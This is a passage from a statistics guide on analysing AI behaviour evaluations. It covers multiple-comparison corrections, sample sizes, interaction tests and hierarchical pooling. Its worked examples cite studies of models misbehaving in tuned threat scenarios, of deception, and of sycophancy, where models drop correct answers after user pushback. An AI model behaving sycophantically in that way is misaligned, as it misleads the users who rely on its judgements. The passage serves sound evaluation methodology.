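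In one scenario, the fault was a limit that slowed a program down by restricting its processor time. The estimated benefit of the records changed as the researchers collected more runs:

| Runs per arm | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.17 |
| 20 | +0.091 |
| 40 | −0.031 |

Scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 between runs. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.08 to 0.13, so an estimate of +0.17 could easily arise by chance. The later estimates weren't significant either, and the last one doesn't show that the records do harm.

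In another scenario, three runs per arm gave a larger estimate of +0.41. With 40 runs, both arms scored about 0.91. The three original control runs had all happened to run out of time.

Chance may not explain the whole change in the first scenario. The 40 runs were a separate experiment from the earlier one, and the average score with the records barely moved between them, from 0.68 to 0.69, while the control average rose from 0.59 to 0.72. That rise is larger than chance would easily produce, so something else about the setup may have changed. Either way, a researcher who stopped after three runs would have reported a benefit that later data didn't support.

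### Comparisons that nobody counts

A researcher can have a multiple comparisons problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that researchers often choose their analysis after seeing the data, and would have chosen a different but equally reasonable one if the data had been different. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, so the tests they might have run also count.

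In the voting study, one of their examples, the main finding was that ovulation made single women more liberal and married women more conservative. But the researchers' theory could also have explained the reverse pattern, or a shift in the same direction for all women. The researchers also had to choose how to classify women living with a partner, and counted them with the married women.

One study compared days 7 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17 to 25. Another, on women's clothing, compared days 6 to 14 with all the other days. The two studies were based on similar ideas and appeared in the same journal in the same year, and both found significant effects. Gelman and Loken don't accuse either team of trying many analyses and hiding the failures. Each choice can seem like the only natural one to someone who has seen only one dataset.

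Behaviour sweeps involve similar choices:

| Choice | Reasonable alternatives |
|---|---|
| Grader | Any of three judge models, or a majority vote |
| Threshold | A severity score of at least 5 out of 10, or at least 7 |
| Exclusions | Keep or drop runs in which the actor refused, ran out of time, or said it was being tested |
| Subgroup | All models, reasoning models, the newest models, or one developer's models |

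The exclusions are three separate yes/no decisions, which allow eight combinations. Together, the four choices allow 4 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 256 analyses of one dataset. The analyses overlap, so the chance of a false positive is lower than with 256 independent tests, but still well above 5%. The choice of grader alone can determine the result, as it did in the study of emails between trading agents.

Even one division into subgroups noticeably raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a researcher splits the models into two equal groups, such as those that reason before answering and those that don't. The researcher could then report an effect across all the models, an effect in either group alone, or a difference between the groups. If the prompt has no effect on any model, at least one of these four tests will still be significant about 13% of the time. A researcher who looks at the data first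 and runs only the most promising test has roughly the same chance of a false positive.

When to stop collecting data is another choice. If a researcher plans 500 trajectories per arm but checks the p-value after every 100 and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, the false positive rate rises to about 14%. Writing down the choices before collecting the data avoids these problems (see "Reporting results so that apparent effects are not over-read").

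### The most extreme model

Picking out the most sensitive model after seeing the results is an easy mistake, because it feels like describing the data. Suppose the changed prompt raises the behaviour by exactly two points in all 20 actors, and the researcher combines the five scenario families to get 500 trajectories per arm for each actor. If the trajectories are independent, each actor's estimate has a standard error of about 2 points.

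On average, the largest of the 20 estimates will be a rise of 5.7 points and the smallest a fall of 1.7 points. A report could easily describe one model as highly sensitive to the prompt and another as resistant to it, although they respond identically. A test that compared these two models as if the researcher had chosen them in advance would typically give a p-value of about 0.01.

If the researcher ran the most extreme model again, the new estimate would be about two points on average. This is *regression to the mean*. A result that stands out usually does so partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to a repeat. The original estimate is therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour, though it may be a good reason to collect more data. Shrinking extreme estimates towards the average also helps (see "Pooling models and scenarios in one analysis").

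### Circular analysis

Researchers make a related mistake, called *circular analysis*, when they use the same data to choose what to study and to measure it. The problem is well known in brain imaging. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 imaging studies, cites several that used one group to choose which brain regions to examine and then compared that group with another in those regions. Because the regions were chosen to fit the first group's data, a difference was likely even if the groups were alike.

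The equivalent in a behaviour sweep is the earlier case of a researcher who adjusts a scenario until the model misbehaves and then removes the threat. Suppose the threat has no effect, and the researcher writes 30 drafts that contain it and runs each one 20 times. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 10% in every draft, the draft with the most misbehaviour will show it in about 5 of its 20 runs, or 25%.

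The researcher picks this draft, removes the threat and runs it 20 more times. The behaviour now appears in about 2 runs, or 10%. The rate would have fallen just as much if the researcher had left the threat in and run the scenario again, so the 15-point drop doesn't show that the threat mattered.

Researchers can fix this part of the problem by discarding the runs they used to choose the draft and collecting new ones in both arms. The behaviour would then appear in about 10% of the chosen draft's new runs, with or without the threat.

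New runs can also confirm a real effect. Odmark and colleagues tested three scenarios with 20 runs per arm, and only one showed a significant benefit from past records, an increase of 0.058. Three tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result alone was weak evidence. New runs of that scenario, with different limits on how many records the agent could draw on, gave increases of 0.083 to 0.109, all significant, so the effect is probably real.

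But fresh runs don't solve the whole problem, because drafts also differ in their true rates. Some wording makes misbehaviour more likely only in combination with the threat. Suppose the drafts' true rates average 10% in each arm, so the threat has no effect on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.6 between the arms. If the researcher picks the draft with the highest true rate when the threat is present, its rate will be about 20% with the threat and about 16% without it. Fresh runs will confirm this four-point gap because it is real for this draft. But the gap exists because the researcher selected the draft for its high rate with the threat, so it isn't evidence that threats increase misbehaviour in general.

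Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this second bias by testing each adjustment on randomly drawn combinations of circumstances. In the example, this would mean judging each draft by its average rate across runs with and without the threat. A draft could then be chosen for a high rate in either arm, so selection wouldn't favour either one. The chosen draft's expected gap would equal the average gap across all drafts, which is zero here.

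This works fully only if the drafts' rates vary equally in both arms. If they vary more in the threat arm, selecting on the average still favours drafts with a larger gap, but less strongly than selecting on the threat arm alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models, because a scenario tuned on one model tends to make that model look worse than the others. Neither measure makes the scenarios typical of ordinary use. They acknowledge that they still optimised the environments to produce misbehaviour, and that it's unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings.

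### Significant in model A but not in model B

Researchers who run sweeps often claim that a change of prompt affects some models but not others. They sometimes base this claim on which models had significant effects, but that isn't a valid way to compare models.

Suppose each arm has 100 trajectories. In model A, the behaviour rises from 10 occurrences to 20, with a p-value just under 0.05. In model B, it rises from 10 to 15, with a p-value of about 0.28. The effect in A is 5 percentage points larger than in B, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.8 percentage points. The p-value for the difference is about 0.46, so there is almost no evidence that the models respond differently.

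Gelman (2005) gives a similar example in *The difference* and calls the mistake surprisingly common. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which isn't. The difference is 15, with a standard error of about 14.

The mistake is especially easy to make when power is moderate. If two models have the same true effect and each test has 50% power, then half the time one result will be significant and the other won't. If 20 models all have that effect, about ten will appear "sensitive" and ten "robust". The three models that did significantly worse on the rewritten maths problems aren't necessarily more fragile than the 21 that showed no significant difference.

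The correct approach is to test the difference between the two effects directly, which is an *interaction test*. The quantity to estimate is a gap between gaps:

```
interaction = (changed rate − control rate in model A) − (changed rate − control rate in model B)
```

The estimate's variance is the sum of the variances of all four measured rates. As with an ordinary gap, the researcher divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result with 1.96.

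This test needs much more data. Suppose the prompt raises the behaviour from 10% to 12% in model A and leaves it at 10% in model B. The four variances add up to 0.3756, so detecting the two-point interaction with 80% power takes 7.85 × 0.3756 / 0.0004, or about 7,400 trajectories in each arm. With four arms, the total is about 29,500, compared with 7,676 for detecting the effect in model A alone.

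The required sample is about four times as large because splitting it into four arms instead of two doubles the variance of each rate, and combining four rates instead of two doubles the variance again. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) reaches its larger figure by also assuming a smaller effect. An interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect, which is the average effect across both groups, so it needs four times the sample. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the required sample grows by another factor of four, for a total of 16.

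How the models differ determines whether to expect a factor of four or sixteen. In the example above, the effect disappears in model B, so the interaction is as large as the effect in model A. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the second group's effect is only 70% smaller, a researcher who used 100 people for the original comparison needs 800 to test the interaction. If the prompt raises the behaviour in one model and lowers it in the other, the interaction is larger than either effect and easier to detect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* notes that interactions are often modest, so researchers shouldn't assume a reversal when choosing a sample size without good reason.

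With 20 models, there are 190 pairs to compare. Even if all the models respond identically, nine or ten pairs will differ significantly on average. In the running example, with 100 trajectories per arm, two models' effects in one scenario family would have to differ by about 17 or 18 points for the sweep to have 80% power to detect the difference.

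## Corrections for many tests and what they cost in trajectories

A sweep with 100 cells, or 190 pairs of models, needs a stricter standard than a p-value below 0.05 in each test. Researchers usually control one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in the family of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counted as zero if there are none.

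*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a less demanding alternative to the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false. If no effect is real, the two rates are equal, because any significant result is then false. If some effects are real, the false discovery rate is lower, so a researcher who controls it at 5% can declare more results significant.

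### Three procedures on the same five p-values

Suppose a researcher tests one actor in five scenario families and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.019, 0.035 and 0.20. Without a correction, four of the five are significant.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides alpha by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/5, or 0.01, and only the first result is significant.

*Holm's method* starts with the smallest p-value and loosens the threshold after each significant result. The researcher compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Here the second-smallest, 0.011, is below 0.0125, but the third, 0.019, is above 0.0167, so two results are significant.

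The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* (BH) uses thresholds that rise in equal steps: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The researcher starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is at or below its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant. Here 0.20 is above 0.05, but 0.035 is below 0.04, so four results are significant. If the third p-value were 0.032, it would be above its threshold of 0.03 but still count as significant, because the fourth is below its threshold.

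| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | BH threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant |
| 0.011 | 0.01, no | 0.0125, significant | 0.02, significant |
| 0.019 | 0.01, no | 0.0167, no | 0.03, significant |
| 0.035 | 0.01, no | not reached | 0.04, significant |
| 0.20 | 0.01, no | not reached | 0.05, no |

Many papers instead report *adjusted p-values*, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The second result's adjusted p-value is 0.055 under Bonferroni, 0.044 under Holm and 0.028 under BH.

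### What the procedures guarantee when tests are correlated

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% no matter how the tests depend on each other. Each of the m tests has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of these chances, which is at most 0.05.

Holm gives the same guarantee. If k of the tested effects don't exist, then by Bonferroni's reasoning there is at least a 95% chance that all k of their p-values are above 0.05/k. In that case, when the researcher reaches the first of them, at least k tests remain, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/k and the procedure stops there. Holm also detects every effect that Bonferroni detects, so it is the better choice for analysing data. Bonferroni is still convenient for planning because its threshold doesn't depend on the results.

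Benjamini and Hochberg proved that BH controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others more likely. This covers comparisons of many treatments with one control, such as 100 changed prompts against a single control arm. For correlated normal statistics, the proof applies only to one-sided tests, but in simulations BH usually controls the rate for two-sided tests too.

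The false discovery rate is an average over many sweeps, and the share of findings that are false can be much higher in a particular sweep. If none of the 100 prompts has an effect, BH produces false positives in no more than 5% of sweeps, but a control arm whose result is extreme by chance can produce many at once.

For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli give a more conservative version of BH, which divides alpha by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With five tests the divisor is 2.28, the first two thresholds are 0.0044 and 0.0088, and only the first of the five p-values is significant. With 100 tests the divisor is 5.19.

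Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence, so they are stricter than necessary when cells are strongly correlated. A *permutation test of the maximum statistic* estimates the right threshold from the data:

1. For each scenario, swap the labels of the two arms with probability one half, making the same swap for every actor.
2. Recalculate the test statistic in all 100 cells and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
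3. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value that the largest statistic exceeds only 5% of the time. A cell in the real data is significant if its statistic is above that value.

If the prompt has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, so the relabelled datasets show how large the largest statistic tends to be by chance. Swapping the labels for all actors together preserves the correlation between the actors' results. In the earlier extreme case, where all 20 actors give identical results within each scenario family, the threshold would be about 2.57 standard errors, compared with 3.48 under Bonferroni. With independent cells, the two would be almost the same. The method needs a reasonable number of scenarios, since four allow only 16 ways to assign the labels.

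### What the correction costs

Bonferroni gives each of the 100 cells an alpha of 0.0005, which raises the `z_α/2` term in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.48:

```
n = (3.48 + 0.84)² × 0.1956 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,140 trajectories per arm
```

This is 2.4 times the original requirement of 3,838. A researcher who planned for 3,838 trajectories per arm and applied the Bonferroni correction afterwards would have 25% power instead of 80%.

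| Tests | Alpha per test | Trajectories per arm | Compared with one test | Total for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3,838 | 1.0 times | 7,676 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5,711 | 1.5 times | 57,110 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 7,305 | 1.9 times | 292,200 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 9,136 | 2.4 times | 1,827,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 11,728 | 3.1 times | 23,456,000 |

The row for 20 tests describes a sweep that pools the five scenario families and runs one test per actor. These figures assume independent trajectories, and pooling also assumes that the prompt has a similar effect in every scenario family.

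The number of trajectories needed per test grows slowly with the number of tests because the tails of a bell curve thin out very fast. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors less than doubles it but makes a false positive 100 times rarer. The chance of exceeding a threshold of z standard errors falls roughly in line with e^(−z²/2), so z² only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tests. In this example, each tenfold increase in tests adds about 2,600 trajectories per arm.

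Even without a correction, 100 cells need 100 times as many trajectories as one. Going from 100 tests to 20 saves about 1.5 million trajectories, mostly because there are fewer arms to fill. The looser significance threshold reduces the number needed per arm by only a fifth.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't make up for having too few trajectories. With 100 trajectories per arm, Bonferroni raises the smallest detectable increase in a cell from 14.7 points to about 24, and lowers the power to detect a two-point effect from 7% to about 0.1%. It removes most false positives, but also most detections of real effects this small. The observed gap in a cell would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so any detection of the two-point effect would exaggerate it more than sevenfold.

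Holm and BH cost less than Bonferroni when many effects are real. The table gives the approximate number of trajectories per arm needed to detect 80% of the real two-point effects among 100 cells:

| Cells with a real effect | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,140 | 9,090 | 7,500 | 9,420 |
| 20 | 9,140 | 8,940 | 5,920 | 7,850 |
| 100 | 9,140 | 7,300 | 4,100 | 6,010 |

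BH requires only 7% more trajectories than no correction if the prompt affects every cell, but nearly twice as many if it affects five. In the five-cell case, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version requires more trajectories than Bonferroni and gives a weaker guarantee. Newer methods use extra information about each test, but they would probably help little in a sweep of this size. In simulations, *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology* found that one such method had no visible advantage over BH unless there were at least several thousand tests.

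### Choosing the test family

All of these methods require the researcher to decide which tests belong together, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose one cell has a p-value of 0.004:

| Test family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cell alone | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| This actor in all five scenario families | 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| All 20 actors in this scenario family | 20 | 0.0025 | No |
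| All 100 cells | 100 | 0.0005 | No |

BH results also depend on which tests are in the family. If the researcher adds 15 tests with p-values above 0.20 to the five in the earlier example, the significant results fall from four to one. If the 15 extra p-values are all 0.001, the original four remain significant, and the threshold for the fourth rises from 0.04 to 0.0475. A researcher could therefore make a weak result significant by adding comparisons that were certain to be significant.

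The most defensible family contains all the tests that could have supported the same claim. If the claim is that the prompt affects some models in some situations, any of the 100 cells could have supported it, so all 100 belong together. If the report draws a separate conclusion about each scenario family, correcting within each one is reasonable. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of deception in language models, applies the Holm correction within each preregistered family of hypotheses. With separate corrections, the chance of at least one false positive across five independent families is about 23%, which is too high if the researcher then presents the most striking of the five as the main finding.

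Some claims need no correction. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* distinguishes tests of whether *any* effect exists from tests of whether *all* of them do. To claim that the prompt affects every one of 20 actors, a researcher needs all 20 p-values to be below 0.05. This standard is already demanding, because for an 80% chance that all 20 independent tests pass, each needs about 99% power, or roughly 8,800 trajectories per arm.

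Naming one primary hypothesis in advance, such as an average increase across all actors and scenario families, needs the fewest trajectories. If the running example's 20,000 trajectories are independent, they are easily enough for this single test, but a Bonferroni-corrected test of each actor on the same trajectories would have only about 2% power.

Researchers can also test several hypotheses in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first non-significant result. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% because they can get a false positive only if the first non-existent effect in the sequence tests as significant. If the five p-values came in the order 0.011, 0.001, 0.035, 0.20, 0.019, the first three would count as significant, but the last would not because testing would stop at 0.20. If 0.20 came first, none would count. Researchers therefore have to choose the order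 before seeing the results, based on which effects matter most or are most likely to exist.

*Gatekeeping* applies the same idea to groups of tests. The researcher might test the average effect first and, only if it is significant, use Holm to test the 20 actors. If the average effect is zero, the researcher goes on to test the actors only 5% of the time. If it is not zero, Holm limits the chance of any false positive among the actors to 5%.

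*IatroBench* (2026) shows why the order of tests should be explicit from the start. It preregistered a separate test for each model of whether the model omits more when a layperson asks a clinical question than when a physician does, with a Holm correction across models. Three of the five models showed a significant difference. The researchers then added a test of the models' average and listed it as a departure from the plan. If they had registered the average as the primary hypothesis, it would have needed no correction.

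MDRC's *Estimating Statistical Power When Using Multiple Testing Procedures* advises researchers to specify all their tests and corrections in advance, but there is no agreed rule about which tests a correction should cover. *Contract farming and rural transformation*, a paper on a field experiment in Benin, notes that some researchers correct across outcomes, others across subgroups, and others across both.

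The choice of family matters less when effects are large. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied the Holm correction to its registered tests, and no verdict changed. Correcting across a wider set of 16 tests left 15 significant. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), 7 of 16 primary tests were significant before correction and 6 afterwards. The test that lost significance was a negative control, where the method should find nothing.

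### Comparing every model with every other

Comparing every pair of models on a leaderboard of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, so the number of tests grows much faster than the number of models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends starting with an *omnibus test*, a test of whether the models differ at all, and then running corrected tests on the pairs. The omnibus test is a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which removes differences in question difficulty and compares the spread of the models' averages with the remaining noise.

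Mandujano Reyes first simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, compared with 4.2% under Bonferroni and 5.2% for the omnibus test. Six independent tests would have a 26.5% chance of at least one false positive. The simulated rate is lower because the pairs share models, so a model that scores well by chance affects three comparisons.

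The paper then compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where they scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The omnibus test gave a p-value of 0.0005, which would have been 0.013 if the test had ignored that all the models answered the same questions. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 after either Bonferroni or Holm. In a mixed-effects model, which includes random variation between subjects and questions, the third pair was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

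With the reported standard error of 1.28 points, a single planned comparison could reliably detect a gap of 3.6 points. Correcting for 15 comparisons raises this to 4.8 points, close to the 5.3-point gap between the best and worst models, so the test set was too small to rank most of these models. The analysis accounts for some subjects being harder for every model, but not for the gap between two models varying by subject, which Kotawala found on the same benchmark. Allowing for that variation would make the models even harder to rank.

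An omnibus test can't replace the corrections, because it limits false positives only when all the models are equal. If one model is clearly worse than the rest, the omnibus test will almost always be significant, and uncorrected comparisons among the others will produce false positives about as often as they would without it. Holm's correction controls the family-wise error rate with or without an omnibus test first.

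Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction across all 36 pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Only overall scores were public, so the tests couldn't compare models question by question. A paired analysis that did so might find significant differences between more of the models.

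Chandrahas argues that all 36 pairs belong in the family, including those nobody reports. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) similarly corrects for all 28 pairs of systems, so that the size of the family doesn't depend on which systems score highest. Counting every pair is good practice, but it made no difference in the MMLU example. There, 33 of the 36 pairs were clearly significant, so Holm would multiply the smallest of the three remaining p-values by three whether the family had all 36 pairs or only the 8 neighbouring ones. The choice of error rate mattered more, because a normal approximation puts those three p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03, and all 36 gaps would therefore be significant under BH.

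Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models fill in a Lithuanian workplace survey as if they were particular employees, using the profiles of 100 real employees. They measured the detectable difference in *Cohen's d*, which is a difference divided by its standard deviation. With 100 respondents and 80% power, a single paired comparison can detect a d of 0.28. The 37 models form 666 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons lowers alpha to 0.000075 and raises the detectable d to 0.48.

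Detecting a d of 0.28 after the correction would take about 294 respondents, more than the 263 who answered the original survey. Comparing each model with one reference model would take only 36 tests and could detect a d of about 0.40. The d of 0.48 is a worst case for Holm because it uses the threshold for the smallest p-value, and later thresholds are looser.

### The dispute over exploratory comparisons

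Researchers disagree about whether exploratory comparisons need any correction. Regulators require confirmatory drug trials to control the family-wise error rate, as *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* explains. A false positive in an exploratory sweep, however, may only lead to another experiment.

*The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects that under a correction, whether one variable is significant depends on how many others the researcher tested. The same result can be significant in a set of 5 tests but not in a set of 20. The paper traces the corrections to industrial quality control, where a defect in any one characteristic means rejecting the whole batch. A sweep rarely calls for that kind of decision, and applying a correction as if it did can hide most of the real effects.

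Testing more cells doesn't change the evidence in any one cell, but the number of cells matters when the researcher chooses which ones to write about. With 100 independent tests and no real effects, the smallest p-value is below 0.007 about half the time. A p-value of 0.007 is therefore fairly strong evidence against chance if the researcher planned to test only that cell, but almost no evidence if the researcher picked the cell because it had the smallest p-value of the 100.

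Papers differ in which tests they correct. *Before the Word* (2026) uses BH within its defined families and leaves exploratory analyses uncorrected. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) applies BH to all 42 of its exploratory tests as one family, pooled across three models, and reports the raw and adjusted p-values side by side. Reporting both is the better default for a sweep because it requires no extra trajectories, and readers who object to the correction can use the raw values.

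Retesting significant results on new data can serve much the same purpose as a correction. In the earlier example with 20 real effects among 100 cells, an uncorrected sweep with 80% power yields about 16 real detections and 4 false ones. Repeating only the 20 significant tests on fresh trajectories would require a fifth more trajectories and leave about 13 real detections and 0.2 false ones. Hierarchical Bayesian models are another alternative (see "Pooling models and scenarios in one analysis").

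### A sycophancy study that declined to correct

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gives explicit reasons for not correcting. The study asked six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whether 200 hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive. Half were fake. In one condition, the user then disagreed with the model's answer and asked it to reconsider. All six models called more reviews truthful in this condition than in the baseline. The last three columns apply the corrections to the published p-values:

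| Model | Rise (points) | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 0.003 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 0.012 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 0.015 | No | Yes | Yes |
| o3 | 11 | 0.029 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0.126 | No | No | No |

Jittham reports a pooled rise of 12.8 points from 1,200 judgements per arm, with a z-statistic of 5.72. But the six rises average 11.2 points, which fits the z-statistic better.

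One reason for not correcting is that the primary hypothesis was tested with a single pooled test. This is sound if Jittham chose the test before seeing the data, and the p-value is small enough that the result would remain significant after any plausible correction anyway.

Another reason is that the comparisons for individual models were exploratory. That is also reasonable, but exploratory results should then not appear in the headline claims. The abstract states that more capable models show larger effects, although the three reasoning models rose by 11.3 points on average and the other three by 11.0.

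Jittham also points out that the paper reports effect sizes and confidence intervals throughout. These help readers judge each result, but ordinary 95% intervals have the same problem as uncorrected p-values. With six independent intervals, there is about a 26% chance that at least one misses its true value.

The single-model tests had a stated power of 0.42 to 0.80, so they were poorly suited to separating susceptible models from resistant ones. If all six models were equally susceptible, with a Cohen's h of 0.24 to match the pooled rise, about four would show a significant result without a correction and about two after Bonferroni. The actual counts were five and two. GPT-4.1's result is also hard to interpret because the model already called 92.5% of reviews truthful in the baseline, which left little room for a rise.

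Jittham argues that a consistent pattern in five of six models is stronger evidence than any single comparison. Its strength depends on whether the models are independent. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. If models from the same developer always moved together, there would be only three independent results, and all three would agree 25% of the time.

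Language models are probably not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% for random guesses. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models regardless of developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar errors.

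Choosing one model per developer may therefore not be enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. Averaging three such models gives about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, by the effective sample size formula.

These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, but the analysis of a sweep depends on whether they respond in the same way to a changed prompt. Two models could make mistakes on the same reviews and still respond differently when a user disagrees. Comparing the same reviews in both arms would also cancel much of the shared difficulty. The correlation between models' responses to the changed prompt therefore has to come from the sweep's own data.

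Jittham's pooled result remains significant at the 0.05 level even under pessimistic assumptions. If the six models responded identically to every review, the 1,200 judgements per arm would amount to only 200 independent ones, and the z-statistic would fall from 5.72 to about 2.3, with a p-value of 0.02. A t-test that treats the three developers' averages of 7.5, 13 and 13 points as the only data gives a p-value of about 0.03, although three values are too few to check the test's assumptions.

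The published figures appear inconsistent, which is more worrying than the lack of a correction. When the user disagreed, the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. If their first answers were as accurate as in the baseline, which used the same prompt at temperature 0, accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3.

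## Pooling models and scenarios in one analysis

Corrections for multiple tests make it harder for a cell to count as significant, but they don't make its estimate more accurate. An alternative is to analyse all the cells together, so that each cell's estimate also draws on data from the others.

### Three analyses of one sweep

An analysis with *no pooling* treats each cell as a separate experiment. In the running example, with 100 trajectories per arm, each cell's estimate has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and each test has 7% power.

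*Complete pooling* assumes that the changed prompt has the same effect on every actor in every scenario and estimates that effect from all 20,000 trajectories. If the trajectories are independent, the standard error falls to 0.44 points, which is easily small enough to detect the two-point rise. But the estimate won't show which actors or scenarios respond to the prompt.

Complete pooling still has to allow for different baseline rates. Suppose actor A misbehaves in 50% of runs and actor B in 5%, and the changed prompt affects neither. If A has 200 control trajectories and 100 with the changed prompt, and B has the reverse, the merged rates are 35% for control and 20% for the changed prompt. The prompt appears to cut the behaviour by 15 points, but only because the two conditions contain different mixes of actors. Giving each cell its own baseline in the analysis removes this false effect.

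*Partial pooling* lies between the two. It assumes that the effects in different cells vary around a common average, and it pulls each cell's estimate towards that average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The noisier the cell's own data, the stronger the pull:

```
weight = (1/SE²) / (1/SE² + 1/SD²)
new estimate = average + weight × (cell's own estimate − average)
```

SE is the standard error of the cell's estimate, and SD is the standard deviation of the true effects across cells. Suppose a cell with 200 trajectories per arm shows a rise of 8 points with a standard error of 3.1, while the true effects average 1 point with a standard deviation of 2. The weight is 0.104 / (0.104 + 0.25), or 0.29, so the new estimate is 1 + 0.29 × (8 − 1), or about 3 points.

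Taken alone, the 8-point rise has a p-value of 0.01. After shrinkage, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.4 points. It is narrower than the original interval, because the other cells add information, but it now includes zero. With more data in the cell, the same 8-point estimate would shrink less:

| Trajectories per arm | Standard error (points) | Weight on the cell's own data | New estimate (points) |
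|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 6.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 7.8 |

Shrinkage also reduces the exaggeration in the most extreme model's estimate. In the earlier example of 20 actors with identical two-point effects, the estimates ranged from about −1.7 to 5.7 points. That spread is no wider than chance would produce, so partial pooling would usually give a small SD for the effects across actors and pull all 20 estimates close to two points.

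### Writing the model down

In practice, the researcher doesn't know the average effect or the SD, and estimates both along with everything else in a *hierarchical* or *multilevel* model. For a sweep with yes/no outcomes, a hierarchical logistic regression could look like this:

```
log odds of the behaviour = b + aᵢ + sⱼ + T × (d + uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢⱼ)
```

T is 0 in the control arm and 1 in the changed-prompt arm. The terms outside the bracket describe the baseline: b is the overall level, aᵢ is how prone actor i is to the behaviour, and sⱼ is how strongly scenario j provokes it. Inside the bracket, d is the average effect of the changed prompt. The effect differs by actor (uᵢ), by scenario (vⱼ) and by the combination of the two (wᵢⱼ).

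For a typical actor and scenario in the running example, b is −2.20, the log odds of a 10% rate, and d is 0.205, which raises the rate to 12%. If the uᵢ have a standard deviation of 0.2, an actor whose uᵢ is one standard deviation above average goes from 10% to about 14%, while an actor whose uᵢ is one standard deviation below average stays at about 10%.

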